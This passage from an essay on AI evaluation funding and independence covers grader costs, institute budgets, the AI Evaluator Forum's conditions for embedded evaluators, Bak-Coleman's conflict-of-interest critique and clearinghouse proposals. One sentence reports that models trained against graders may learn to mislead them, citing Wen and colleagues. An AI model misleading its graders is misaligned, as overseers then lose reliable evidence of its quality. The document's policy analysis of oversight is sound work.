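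Graders used in training probably cost much less per answer than MedHELM's jury of model judges, but their total cost can still be large. If Anthropic used 5% of its research computing in the first half of 2026 to grade and test models, that computing cost more than $220 million, or about five times the UK institute's budget for the same months.

Developers also pay other companies for graders, rubrics and tasks. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024 and its rival Scale AI $870 million, mainly from organizing people to write and label data for AI developers. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals for similar work, raised $350 million from investors in October 2025 at a valuation of $10 billion, which suggests that they expect developers to keep buying expert judgment.

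Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their work is evaluation. The same lawyer can write a sample contract for training and then grade one written by a model. If just 5% of Surge and Scale's combined 2024 revenue came from testing, that would be about $94 million, again more than the UK institute's annual budget. Arena's revenue is easier to classify because its business is evaluation. In December 2025, its annualized revenue was more than $30 million, three times the maximum Congress allowed the US institute in 2024.

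No one has shown that evaluation as a whole is underfunded, and the claim may well be false. The answer depends heavily on whether a grader used in training counts as evaluation or as part of building the model. If it counts as part of building the model, total spending on evaluation is probably a small fraction of spending on capabilities. If it counts as evaluation, the fraction could be substantial, and the two budgets can't be separated because the same expense pays for both.

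There are good reasons not to count spending on graders used in training in full as spending on evaluation. Such a grader helps the developer raise a score, and the model learns whatever earns that score, which may include misleading the grader, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments. The developer then needs a fresh test to find out whether the model has improved. A developer could therefore spend heavily on graders and still have little evidence about the model's quality.

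The rubrics and scores also stay inside the company, so a hospital choosing between two models can't use them.

### Where the gap is demonstrated

The gap is clearest in government spending. The UK and US institutes' budgets are tens of millions of dollars a year at most, compared with billions at each leading developer. The table leaves out other countries' institutes and university work funded by ordinary research grants, but that spending would have to be implausibly large to change the comparison.

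The gap is also clear for independent evaluation, meaning work by groups that the developer doesn't own or control. If every outside sum in the table had been spent in a single year, the total, including Arena's $30 million, would be about $160 million. That overstates annual spending, because some of the grants last longer. Arena also may not count as independent, because it earns money from companies whose models it ranks. Even so, $160 million is only about a third of 1% of the roughly $46.7 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI together spent in 2025. For the share to reach 4%, evaluators missing from the table would have to spend more than ten times as much as all the ones in it.

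This gap doesn't prove that evaluation needs more money. Testing a car costs much less than designing one, and an evaluator can use the same set of tasks on every company's models. Evidence of underfunding would be useful evaluations that don't happen because nobody can pay for them. Hugging Face's account of university groups running out of money is evidence of that, and so is the habit of running an agent benchmark only once.

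A bigger budget can't buy evaluators access to AI companies, though. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took the equivalent of roughly half a year of one person's work, which plenty of foundations could afford. The study was rare because Anthropic let METR in.

### Who pays for outside evaluators

The obvious funders of outside evaluation, including the developers themselves, have an interest in the result. In Anthropic's 2024 program, successful applicants built a pilot over a few weeks, after which the company might expand the work or agree to buy the finished evaluation. The terms let applicants share or sell their work elsewhere, but it was unclear at the time how Anthropic would share the results with the industry, according to The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools*. The company's wellbeing program is more open. Grantees have to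 publish their evaluations so that any developer can use them, and Anthropic promises that they will work independently, though it chose the topic and picks the grantees.

Charitable funding can also have ties to AI companies, as AVERI's donors include their employees. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), Brundage presents this as a strength, since these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. A skeptic could reply that many employees of AI companies also own shares in them.

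The question became more pressing in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies publicly supported placing outside evaluators inside their companies. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, responded on September 18 with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan.

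The signatories set five conditions:

- **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it. No payment may depend on what the evaluator finds.
- **Different views.** Each company should take in several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- **Openness.** Evaluators should be able to talk directly to the company's board and publish their findings. The company may redact only for reasons such as security or privacy, and only within a time limit.
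- **Protection from retaliation.** Companies should not punish evaluators for unflattering findings, in court or by other means, and evaluators need funding that they can count on even after such findings.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, apart from customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

The first condition rules out a bonus for a good report, but it still allows a developer to pay a flat fee agreed beforehand. An evaluator who wants to be paid again next year would then still have a reason to be lenient this year. The fourth condition is meant to address this, but the letter does not specify what kind of funding would work.

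Several of the signatories run evaluation groups that could get work from such arrangements, but that doesn't make the conditions wrong. Most of the conditions would make evaluators' work easier and their reports more believable. Anthropic seems willing to accept at least the basic idea. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, the company will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but would slow down development only if the whole industry did.

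### Bak-Coleman's criticism

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) questions whether the Forum's own members meet the letter's first condition. Bak-Coleman mapped the ties among the Forum's twelve member organizations, AI companies, and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI safety. In the pattern Bak-Coleman describes, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund the evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one member group, for instance, had earlier worked at OpenAI and at one of these charities. Bak-Coleman allows for exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

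Bak-Coleman judged independence by METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, whose test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment less. Most people would probably trust a report on pollution less if its authors lived on money from oil investors, even if the money came through a charity. Bak-Coleman expected defenders to reply that some donors have given their stakes to charitable foundations and that former employees have sold their shares, but argued that the structure matters more than any individual's motives.

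This is a good argument about trust but a weaker argument that the evaluations are wrong, because Bak-Coleman did not identify a case where a donor changed a finding. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence that groups in this network can criticize the companies. But a subtler bias, such as evaluators never thinking to ask a certain question, would be hard to detect.

People involved in the Forum answered by pointing to AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman responded on December 3 with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which lists loopholes in the standard. AEF-1 covers whether evaluators currently work for the company they are assessing or its direct competitors, but not whether they left last month, did consulting work there or have an offer to start next month. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about interests from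 the previous four years.

In one example, a METR evaluator working at Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but the AEF-1 checklist recorded "No" under simultaneous employment. The checklist failed, but the example is less damaging than it looks because METR disclosed the talks anyway, and Bak-Coleman links to that disclosure. In another example, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, among others, and the report's checklist did not mention the previous job.

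An evaluator may also have ties to a competitor of the company it assesses. In November, OpenAI announced Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in 2025, as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't forbid the work for that reason alone. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. For comparison, the two American heart associations that write treatment guidelines let experts with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the relevant recommendations.

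The employment loophole would be easy to close. Evaluators could start disclosing their recent interests now, which is all the journal's rule requires. Banning everyone with recent ties could leave nobody qualified, because few people know how to test a leading AI model and many of them learned it at an AI company. Disclosure does much less about the fear of losing future access, since an evaluator who reports every past job may still want to be invited back. In Bak-Coleman's view, AEF-1 also leaves that problem unsolved.

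### A clearinghouse financed by the industry

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh tried to address that fear in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a memo the Federation of American Scientists published ten days after the Forum's letter. They object that AI companies either test their own models or choose who tests them, which nobody would accept from makers of cars, toys, aircraft or medicines.

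They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and use the money to support the auditors. It would also decide which auditor examines which company, so a company could no longer directly reward a lenient auditor with more work or drop a harsh one.

The amounts would be small for the industry. An arbitrary fee of 0.1% of revenue, for example, would have cost Anthropic about $17 million in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would raise $68 million a year from Anthropic alone, nearly four fifths of the UK institute's budget. OpenAI would add about $27 million a year if its revenue stayed at the second-quarter level of $6.7 billion.

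The clearinghouse's weak point is that membership is voluntary. A developer that expects a bad audit can stay out, and a member that pays most of the fees can threaten to leave, which gives the clearinghouse a reason to favor it. Requiring members to pay several years in advance would reduce this pressure, and making the fee compulsory would remove much of it.

AI companies might join if others insisted. Brundage told Fortune that businesses buying AI models could demand audits, and that insurers could require them before covering a company that depends on AI. This pressure would work best for faults that cost a customer money. An insurer has much less reason to care whether a model gives slightly worse advice to people with eating disorders.

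Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a different arrangement for much the same purpose. The government would set safety standards, licensed private organizations would check whether AI systems meet them, and companies that volunteer would get a trusted label and more legal certainty. The organizations would compete for business. If companies can choose among them, some organizations may compete by being lenient, which neutral assignment is supposed to prevent.

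Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends a shared fund run by an independent nonprofit, with advice from industry and civil society. The AI Safety Fund is a precedent, since the nonprofit Meridian Institute initially ran it independently. Running the fund outside the companies could also reduce the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool money.

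Whether a government body or a nonprofit would be more independent depends partly on politics. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which is why they want private auditors to do the technical work. But their clearinghouse would still be a federal body, so an administration that wanted to protect or punish a company could try to influence which auditor that company gets.

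Neutral assignment also requires enough qualified auditors to choose from. If only two groups in the country can judge whether a model can break into a well-defended network, each will audit the same few companies year after year, no matter who assigns them.
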